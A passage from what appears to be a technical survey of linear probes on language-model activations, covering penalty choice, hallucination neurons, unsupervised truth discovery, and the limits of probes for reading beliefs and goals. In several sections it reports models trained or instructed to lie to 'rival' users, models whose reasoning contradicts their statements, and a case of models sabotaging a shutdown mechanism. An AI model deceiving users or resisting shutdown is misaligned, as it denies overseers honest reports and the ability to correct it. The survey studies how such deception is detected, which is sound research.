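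Standardization divides the second number by 10, so the condition becomes w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights that meet this condition with the smallest L2 norm are (0.5, 0.5), and the conflicting case then scores 0.

With an L1 penalty on the original numbers, the probe uses s alone, because a weight of 0.1 on the second number has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the first. After standardization, every pair of non-negative weights that add up to 1 has the same L1 penalty, so the result depends on details of the fitting program.

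| Penalty | Standardized? | Weights | Score when z = 1 and s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | No | (1/101, 10/101) | −0.98 |
| L2 | Yes | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| L1 | No | (0, 0.1) | −1 |
| L1 | Yes | Any non-negative pair adding up to 1 | Anything from −1 to 1 |

The fit is perfect each time, both on the training data and on held-out data from the same source, so cross-validation (choosing the penalty by testing on held-out portions of the data) cannot show which penalty to use. This is another case of aliasing, like that of truth and popularity.

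Rescaling matters because it changes the prior. Dividing an input by its spread σ multiplies its weight by σ, so a prior variance of C on the new weight is the same as a variance of C/σ² on the old one. An analyst who doesn't standardize is assuming that an input with ten times the spread will probably contribute ten times as much to the score. This may be reasonable if the network gives important features a larger spread, but unreasonable if some inputs have a large spread for unrelated reasons.

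Standardization isn't neutral either, because it equalizes the scales of the individual numbers in the activation but not of the directions that combine them. The L1 penalty also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the two standardized inputs into (z + s)/√2 and (z − s)/√2, the tie disappears. The second input is always zero in training, so L1 puts all the weight on the first, and the conflicting case again scores 0. An L1 penalty is easier to justify for the neurons inside a feed-forward layer, each of which applies its own nonlinear function, than for the residual stream, where the choice of axes is more arbitrary.

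Real confounds are rarely perfect. Suppose that in one of 100 training examples s has the opposite sign to z, and that the probe minimizes its squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Its scores for the conflicting case are then:

| λ | Original inputs | Second input divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 10 | −0.41 | 0.17 |
| 100 | −0.88 | 0.02 |

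One counterexample is enough to identify the concept if there is no penalty and no noise. With a penalty of λ = 10 on the original inputs, the probe still mostly follows the confound. More data of the same kind helps here, unlike under perfect aliasing. With 10,000 examples, 100 of them counterexamples, the score at this penalty rises from −0.41 to 0.95.

### From logistic regression to the difference of means

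A difference-of-means direction has no penalty to set, but it is what a logistic probe approaches under a very strong L2 penalty. At the minimum of scikit-learn's formula, the weights satisfy

w = C × sum over examples of (y − p)x

where x is the activation, y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, and p is now the predicted probability that the example is positive. As C shrinks, so do the weights, and with balanced classes every p approaches 1/2. Each positive example then counts +1/2 and each negative one −1/2. With n/2 examples in each class, this gives

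w ≈ (Cn/4) × (mean of positives − mean of negatives)

The weights become very small, but the length of the weight vector doesn't affect how the probe ranks examples. Unbalanced classes give the same direction if the probe has an unpenalized constant term. Otherwise, the larger class has more influence on the direction.

Sadeghi and Becker describe a whole family of directions between the two methods:

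w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (mean of positives − mean of negatives)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how the numbers in the activation vary together among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and the result is the difference of means. When λ is near zero, the formula becomes linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which corrects fully for the covariance. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than LDA, and logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction.

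Probe datasets are usually limited. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, decreasing λ moves the probe toward a direction along which the training examples in each class don't vary, so every positive example gets one score and every negative example gets another. High dimensionality makes this perfect separation easy to achieve.

The directions at the two ends can differ greatly. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that they coincide only if the difference of means is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance, meaning that the covariance matrix scales it without changing its direction. It also proves that their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is at least the ratio of the smallest to the largest within-class variance. If the largest variance is 1,000 times the smallest, the guaranteed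 minimum is only 0.001.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which examines how models handle an instruction hierarchy, compares a difference of means (illustrated at layer 14), a covariance-adjusted direction (layer 26) and logistic regression (layer 20) on Llama-3.1-8B. All three separate the classes cleanly, but the activations have a different geometry around each direction. With the difference of means, the largest remaining source of variation partly overlaps with the probe's direction, which doesn't happen with the other two. Analysts who each used only one of these methods could therefore give different accounts of where and how the model represents the conflict.

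This may also help explain why Ying and colleagues' result for the two Qwen models depended on the penalty. Lowering α from 1 to 10⁻⁴ multiplies the prior variance by 10,000 and moves the probes away from the difference of means. The probe directions compared before and after post-training may therefore reflect different mixtures of class means and covariance.

### Weights and encoding directions

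The covariance correction also makes probe weights hard to interpret. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, and the same mathematics applies to activations. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus a heartbeat, and a second measures only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, which gives weights of (1, −1). The second sensor gets as large a weight as the first because it cancels the heartbeat, even though it contains none of the signal.

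A noise-cancelling weight can even be the largest one. In their next example, the two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first sensor differs between them. The noise in the two sensors is negatively correlated, and the optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2). The second sensor gets a positive weight, twice that of the first, although it has no relation to the class.

To find the direction in which the signal appears, Haufe and colleagues compute the covariance of each input with the probe's output. For a single probe, this "activation pattern" is proportional to the covariance matrix of the inputs times the weights. In the second example it is proportional to (1, 0), the correct direction.

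They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal. The weights of unpenalized logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76, while the activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The weights were also large in a corner of the sensor grid that contained only the distractor, and this error recurred reliably across datasets. Refitting on new data therefore doesn't show whether a weight reflects signal or noise cancellation.

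Sparse weights don't imply a sparse signal, either. Haufe and colleagues point out that a probe with few non-zero weights may extract a signal present in many inputs, and that a probe with many may extract a signal present in only one.

For LDA, the activation pattern is proportional to the difference of means, so the difference of means can also be read as an estimate of how the activations change with the label. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that steering tends to favour directions closer to the difference of means than probing does. However, the estimate includes everything that changes with the label. In the two-input example, every perfectly fitting probe outputs z on the training data, so they all have the same activation pattern, (1, 10). The transformation removes the dependence on the penalty but does not separate the concept from the confound.

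### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used a logistic probe with an L1 penalty to look for neurons associated with hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. A neuron here is one unit inside a feed-forward layer. They took 2,000 trivia questions that a model had answered ten times, either always correctly or always wrongly, and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output on each question. They then trained the probe to pick out the answer tokens of the false responses, and called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons".

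These neurons made up less than 0.1% of the total in each of six models. On trivia questions, probes using them were 70 to 84% accurate, about 14 to 20 percentage points better than probes using the same number of random neurons. Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, drop correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions.

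The H-Neurons paper used an L1 penalty because a sparse set of neurons was expected to drive hallucinations, but the penalty tends to produce a sparse set whether or not that is true. An L1 fit generally has no more non-zero weights than training examples. The probe had at most 4,000 examples, two for each question, so in Gemma-3-4B, which has 348,160 neurons, it could have selected at most about 1.1% of them even if every neuron had carried some signal. A probe on about 35 random neurons in the same model was 62.0% accurate on trivia, compared with 76.9% for the selected neurons, which suggests that some of the signal is widespread.

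Gao and colleagues took a positive weight to mean that a neuron is more active during hallucinations. But an input with no relation to the label can also have a positive weight, as the second example from Haufe and colleagues shows.

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, reanalysed the claim with Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They fitted L1 probes with C = 1 to all 348,160 neurons, using three collections of questions: general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedicine (BioASQ) and web searches (NQ-Open). They then ran three checks on the neurons selected in Gemma:

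1. Does each selected neuron have a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with some neuron that the probe left out?
2. Does the probe select the same neurons when trained on bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the training data? They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.
3. How many of the selected neurons are also among the most heavily weighted ones in an L2 probe?

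| Questions | AUROC | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with others | Bootstrap overlap | Also top-ranked under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.820 | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 0.974 | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 0.628 | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a strongly correlated partner outside the set. An L1 penalty selects almost arbitrarily among neurons this correlated, as in the two-input tie. If ten neurons carry nearly the same signal, L1 tends to keep one or two, and a small change in the data can change which ones. L2 spreads the weight over all ten, so each may rank below a weaker neuron that has no near-duplicates. The count of 19 would be more informative if compared with the same count for randomly chosen neurons, because strong correlations may be common throughout these layers.

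The bootstrap results are less damaging than they may look. Two sets of ten neurons that share six or seven have an overlap of about 0.43 to 0.54, whereas random sets drawn from 348,160 neurons would almost never share any. The estimates are also rough because they use only five resamples for each collection of questions. The probe seems to select from the same groups of neurons each time, but not always the same members. The low agreement with L2 doesn't show that the L1 selection was poor, since the L2 ranking also depends on a prior.

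Detection still worked across both models and all three collections, with AUROC ranging from 0.612 to 0.974, although the web-search results were weak. Cavus and colleagues describe some of their margins as larger than the original ones, but they are comparing AUROC above chance with accuracy above random neurons, which are different quantities.

Some of the best evidence against a unique location comes from testing probes across datasets. The web-search and biomedical probes shared no neurons, yet the web-search probe detected biomedical hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.809, so different neurons can evidently support the same prediction. The trivia and biomedical sets did share four neurons, far more than expected by chance, and one neuron in layer 16 also appeared in MedGemma. No neuron appeared in all three of Gemma's sets.

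The interventions had small effects. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons from the same layers. Their figures support this only weakly. Switching off random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy to 48.2%, more than half the drop seen with the selected neurons, and raised MedGemma's to 50.4%, a larger change than the selected neurons produced. The significance tests compared the altered model with the unaltered one, not with the random control.

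Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models. If these neurons specifically promoted false answers, we might expect suppressing and amplifying them to have opposite effects. General damage to the model could explain why both interventions lowered accuracy, but Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for it. Greater caution could also have lowered accuracy, because they counted refusals as wrong.

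The neurons therefore predict hallucinations and may contribute to them, but they are not the only place where the model represents them. As a stricter control, Cavus and colleagues propose that future work intervene on neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If switching off the correlated neurons that the L1 penalty did not select had the same effect, the penalty would largely explain which neurons were on the original list.

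## Does a truth probe show what a model believes?

Gao and colleagues could check the labels for their hallucination probes because each trivia answer was either right or wrong, but nobody can look up what a network believes. Truth probes usually learn from statements that people have marked as true or false, so their labels record what people know. Where a model is mistaken, or knows something that people don't, those labels don't match its beliefs.

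### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this problem by using no labels. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features in a network would obey. In particular, a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

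1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Compute the activation for each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability p of being true, by minimizing the loss below.

loss = [p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

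The first term rewards consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise a probe could output 0.5 for everything. For "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to make the models more likely to answer wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed accurate, at 83.8%. This result made the method look like a way to find out what a model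 knows when its answers are false, though it comes from a single model.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss can't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 questions per dataset. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers to 600 questions, and each set has a probe with zero loss.

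The proof covers probes of any form, but it doesn't show that a linear probe could compute each of these properties, or that training would find one that did. The probe an analyst gets depends on the probe class, the prompt and the training procedure, none of which is guaranteed to favour truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, alongside two standard methods that look for the most prominent pattern in unlabelled data: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means, which sorts examples into clusters.

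They first gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. All three methods recovered the sentiment well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50%, and PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the random word instead. The CCS results depended on the probe's random starting weights, and in many of the 50 runs the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

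In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's stated opinion rather than the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could be checking whether the last word of the text matches the word attributed to Alice, which wouldn't require a representation of her beliefs. If it matches in one text of a pair, it can't match in the other, so this trivial feature satisfies the consistency rule exactly. In a third experiment, examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about companies while classifying other texts well. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the right answer.

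Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the correct answers were still in the activations. The unsupervised methods failed because another feature was more prominent. CCS also tended to agree with PCA, which ignores logical consistency, so the consistency rule was probably contributing little to CCS's results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that these methods implicitly assume knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the analyst removes the difference between "Yes" and "No".

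Better consistency rules might exclude random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such rules would exclude other people's beliefs. Those beliefs are also fairly consistent, and a model needs to represent them to predict what people write.

### Criteria for a belief

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, two philosophers, had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They tested CCS and a supervised probe by Azaria and Mitchell, originally trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but not on negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, the supervised probe's accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they included negations, even if they had trained it on other negated sentences. They also argued that many properties are as coherent as truth, such as being believed by most Westerners, or being true and easy to verify.

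In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four criteria for calling a representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer | On settled questions, truth coincides with expert consensus and popular opinion |
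| Coherence | The decoded beliefs stay consistent under negation, "and", "or" and rephrasing | Popular opinion can be coherent too |
| Uniformity | The same decoder works across subjects | A confound may also be the same across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text | Testing this requires knowing what the model is trying to do |

Herrmann and Levinstein defend the accuracy criterion as a starting point, even though people and models can have false beliefs. When we interpret a speaker of an unknown language, we first assume that they are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and then work out where they are wrong. But a dataset of obvious things can't include the questions we would most like a model's opinion on, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct.

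Use is the hardest criterion to test. If a researcher edits the representation of a noun from singular to plural, the next verb should become plural too. Beliefs allow no equally simple prediction, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more accurate beliefs but would write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has a representation that meets all four criteria.

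They also thought that researchers couldn't learn a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone, because that behaviour was too limited. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tries to do this by estimating a single hidden number for each case from the model's answers to many different prompts, then checking how well that number predicts each answer. The cases come from screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. If no single number predicts the answers, the model isn't behaving as if it had one stable belief about the case, regardless of what a probe finds.

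### When "true" and "expected" have the same labels

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) showed how labels can make a model appear to have lost or hidden the truth. In the experiment, a language model's system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Secret bit | User | True answer | Prescribed answer |
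|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |

An analyst might train a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is honest, and then apply it to rival trials. On ally trials, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so renaming the labels from "true" to "prescribed" would produce exactly the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing".

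On rival trials the two labels are always opposites, which fixes the relation between the probe's scores. Swapping the positive and negative labels turns every correctly ranked pair of examples into a wrongly ranked one, so an AUROC of a becomes 1 − a. For any probe trained on ally trials, therefore,

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

This follows from the labels and holds for any model. A probe that scores 0.1 for truth on rival trials scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer. Its low truth score doesn't show that the truth is missing from the activations.

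Jayabahu trained several models to play the game by rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, and simply instructed other models to play it. In the main version, each prompt also assigned two random letters to the answers 0 and 1, so a probe couldn't get the answer right just by reading which letter the model was about to write. The table compares probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials. All of them used the final layer and were scored on whether they identified the true answer in the same held-out rival trials.

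| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (mean of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

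The second probe recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the ally-trained probe's 0.006 does not show that Gemma had learned to hide it, though a researcher with only that probe might have concluded this. The result also depends on the layer. In the models where Jayabahu plotted this reversal, the ally-trained probe reached 1.000 at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones.

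The last two models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, so about half of their answers were false by chance. Their ally-trained probes still mostly ranked the true bit correctly. Perfect aliasing makes a reversed score possible, but whether it happens depends on the network and the fitting procedure. A reversed score also doesn't establish that the probe detects the prescribed answer. When a model always gives the prescribed answer, the probe could equally be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

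The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because Jayabahu didn't compare training sets of equal size. Probes trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples instead of about 350, and their examples included rival trials labelled with the truth. Someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving may also have no labelled deceptive examples to train on.

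More importantly, the prompt states the secret bit. A probe could recover it from a copy of the prompt that remains in the residual stream, which hardly counts as reading a belief. Like the colour of a piece in Othello-GPT, the bit is the product of two other features, in this case the user's role and the prescribed answer. No linear probe could compute the bit from those two alone, so the successful probe must be using another feature, and a retained copy of the bit is an obvious candidate.

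In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities in the prompt. For an instructed Gemma model, the probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. It could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests the probe can read something the model has computed. However, no model deceived reliably in this version, and three attempts to train one to do so with reward failed, so the most striking result has been shown only for stated bits.

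There is little evidence that the models use the direction this better probe finds. When Jayabahu added it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In an instructed Gemma model, steering with it at layer 32 varied the share of truthful answers to rivals from 36.5% to 52.4% in trials where the bit was 1. Steering with the ally-trained direction, which was the worse truth probe, varied that share from 16.1% to 92.9%. As Jayabahu notes, such steering pushes every answer the same way, so even the larger effect might be a bias towards answering "1" rather than a change in what the model takes to be true.

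### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often want to know whether a model's internal representation of truth changes between prompts or during training. They can refit the probe for each condition, or fit it once and apply it unchanged (a frozen probe). If they refit it, both the activations and the probe differ between conditions, so they can't tell which caused a difference in scores.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials had AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A frozen probe, fitted on one version's ally trials and tested on the other fourteen versions, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On one version, both probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, so an ordinary validation set would not have shown which was better,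 but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

The amount of deception doesn't explain the spread. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. More likely, some features fit equally well, as in the two-input example, so the penalty determines which ones the probe uses, and a small change in how strongly each one varies can change the result. Jayabahu used scikit-learn's default penalty on unstandardized activations and didn't test whether using another penalty, or fitting the frozen probe under another version of the instruction, would change the comparison.

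Freezing the probe doesn't always help. Jayabahu also applied probes trained on both kinds of trial in the game with a stated bit to the game where Gemma had to infer the bit. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new game reached 1.000 by layer 24. Anyone who saw only the frozen result might have concluded that Gemma didn't represent the inferred bit. A frozen probe tests whether its original direction still works, while refitting tests whether any direction of the same type does. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results.

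### Do truth directions transfer?

If a model had one representation of truth, a single frozen probe should work on many kinds of statement. The evidence is mixed.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes ranked both kinds of statement correctly.

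A probe needs as much information to get an AUROC of 0 as to get an AUROC of 1. One simple explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and the country go together. The labels for "goes together" and "true" are the same in affirmative statements and opposite in negated ones, as with the true and prescribed answers in the ally–rival game.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lies along a general direction that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 in 2024 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space, with one direction of each kind. Poulis and colleagues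 think this result describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of truth directions. A study of only layer 7, or only a later layer, could have reached a different conclusion.

Transfer was worse for statements that require intermediate steps. Statements in one set gave the number of cities, out of two, that are in a given country, and a harder set used five cities. A probe trained on the easier set had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the harder one, while a probe trained on the harder set reached 0.82. The harder statements were also longer, so length may account for part of the drop.

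Asking the model whether a simple factual statement was correct, instead of just presenting the statement, also changed the probe direction, making it almost orthogonal to the original. Differently worded questions gave similar directions to each other. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) finds that truth directions are also sensitive to a premise placed before the statement. This sensitivity may be appropriate, because a belief should change when the model receives relevant evidence. The test is whether the probe's output changes with the premises as a reasonable person's beliefs would.

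Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, on seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. The probes transferred between some datasets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between subjects such as biology and mathematics. Training on all the datasets except the target didn't solve the problem.

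Those failures are direct evidence against a probe that works everywhere. The geometric evidence is weaker. Azizian and colleagues call directions near-orthogonal when their cosine similarity is below 0.5, which includes angles just over 60 degrees. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of the Qwen model they focus on would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Logistic regression weights also include corrections for noise, as Haufe and colleagues showed, so two tasks could share an encoding of truth and still produce different weights.

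Azizian and colleagues also fitted probes with an L1 penalty and found that probes for different tasks mostly shared less than 15% of their inputs. But L1 probes for the same task can also select different inputs, as the hallucination neurons showed, so a fair comparison would need the overlap between two L1 probes for the same task.

They also found that a single probe trained on all seven datasets performed only slightly worse than the seven specialized ones, which complicates the idea that each task needs its own direction. Azizian and colleagues argue that the single probe's direction may just be a sum of seven separate ones, and adding up the specialized probes' weights did work about as well. So one probe can work across every subject in its training data even if the model has no single underlying representation. Success on subjects the probe has never seen is stronger evidence of a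 shared representation.

### Evidence for better transfer

In 2024, *How well do truth probes generalise?* reported on about 1,500 probes of Llama-2-13b-chat, made using eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the achievable accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on. The best probe, which used a difference of means, recovered 92.8%. Linear discriminant analysis did better than other methods on the dataset it was fitted to but worse on new ones, so correcting for the covariance in one dataset may hurt transfer.

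The measure is rather generous, because it divides the probe's accuracy by the accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset. If the best probe for a balanced yes-or-no dataset were right 62.5% of the time, guessing would recover 80% of its accuracy. A commenter raised this concern, and the author replied that the best probes' accuracies had seemed sensible but weren't in the report. Another commenter had found that truth probes transferred better in larger models.

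In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in eight Llama models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes for Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, those for Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and those for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded on all six. In the more capable models, logistic regression, a difference of means, a support vector machine (another linear method) and a small neural network performed similarly. They conclude that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found reflect inconsistent representations in weaker models more than bad probes.

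Bao and colleagues also ran the probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes weren't constructing a truth direction by themselves. In the trained model, probes fitted only to simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on question answering.

They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. Their choice of layer may also have made the smaller models look worse. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction was still as strong as the general one at this layer. A probe at a later layer might have passed on more topics. That possibility weakens the comparison across model sizes but doesn't undermine the largest model's success.

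None of these transfer studies tests all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Good transfer across negation and subjects is evidence of coherence and uniformity. It also rules out simple confounds, such as whether a city and a country go together, but not popular opinion, which also reverses when a statement is negated. Showing that the model uses the direction requires a separate experiment.

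### Probes on models with edited beliefs

A more direct test uses models whose beliefs researchers have deliberately changed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models whose written reasoning shows that they believe the opposite of what they say, and found that activation probes did much worse on them than on models that had only been told to lie.

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) uses frozen truth probes to look for unwanted side effects of editing beliefs. A common way to edit a belief is to train a finished model on synthetic documents that describe a false fact as true. Nutter and colleagues found that this also makes models more willing to treat unrelated made-up people, companies and places as real. In their alternative, grafting, they train the version of the model from before post-training and then add the resulting change to the finished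 model.

They fitted the probes on the unedited model, using 1,600 true and false statements about cities, general facts, numbers and Spanish–English translations. They standardized the activations and used an L2 penalty with C = 0.01, a much tighter prior than the default. They considered only layers at least 40% of the way through the network, and kept those where the probe's AUROC on its own training data was at least 0.95. All of the layers they considered met this threshold, 25 in Qwen3-14B and 49 in Llama-3.3-70B, so the filter excluded none of them.

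In a much stricter validation, Nutter and colleagues trained the probe on three of the four subjects and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each subject. The average AUROC was 0.947 for Qwen and 0.966 for Llama, compared with 1.000 on the training data. The worst single result was 0.846 for Llama and 0.615 for Qwen, so in some layers the Qwen probe barely transferred to one of the subjects.

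They then froze the probes and measured two things on each edited model: whether the probe could still separate ordinary true and false statements, and how much more probable it rated the existence of real things than of made-up ones. The results for Qwen, averaged over four edits, were:

| Measure | Unedited | Grafted | Edited after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary statements, with no system prompt | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.899 |
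| Gap between real and made-up things, in percentage points | 30.0 | 18.6 | 9.7 |

The first row is a check on the second, because a smaller gap would be weak evidence about the model's beliefs if the probe had stopped working on ordinary facts. The probe still works fairly well, but it has weakened most in the models where the gap has shrunk most, so some of the shrinkage may come from the probe.

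Nutter and colleagues also measured belief through the models' answers, using questions such as whether something is real or fictional. Grafting did better on both measures. In their answers, the models still treated real things as real but became much more likely to treat made-up things as real too. But according to the probe, belief in made-up things rose only from 45% to 50% in the models edited after post-training, while belief in real things fell from 76% to 60%. Both figures would also move towards the middle if the frozen probe had become less sensitive. Reporting results from a probe refitted on each edited model alongside those from the frozen probe would help show how much of the change is in the model.

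## Can probes reveal a model's goals or intentions?

Researchers can train a truth probe on statements they know to be true or false, but nobody has a comparable list of a model's goals. To label an example "pursuing goal G", researchers usually rely on what the model did or what it was prompted to do. But the model could have acted that way for other reasons, and the prompt shows only what someone asked for.

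*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that can produce the same behaviour: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a habit learned from reward such as "finish the task", and pursuing a real internal goal. In one case it discusses, researchers saw models sabotage a shutdown mechanism and attributed this to self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to complete the task. A probe trained to separate the sabotaging runs from the others could have scored perfectly whichever explanation was correct.

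### Why behaviour does not identify a goal

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives the value of each outcome to the agent, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees only π and wants to recover R, but many different pairs of p and R satisfy p(R) = π.

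Suppose a robot always turns left at a junction. At least three descriptions fit:

| Agent | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Choose the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Choose the lowest reward |
| Policy follower | 0 | 0 | Turn left whatever the rewards are |

Watching the robot at more junctions doesn't rule out any of the three descriptions, because for any policy one can define a reward of 1 for the action it prescribes and 0 for every other action.

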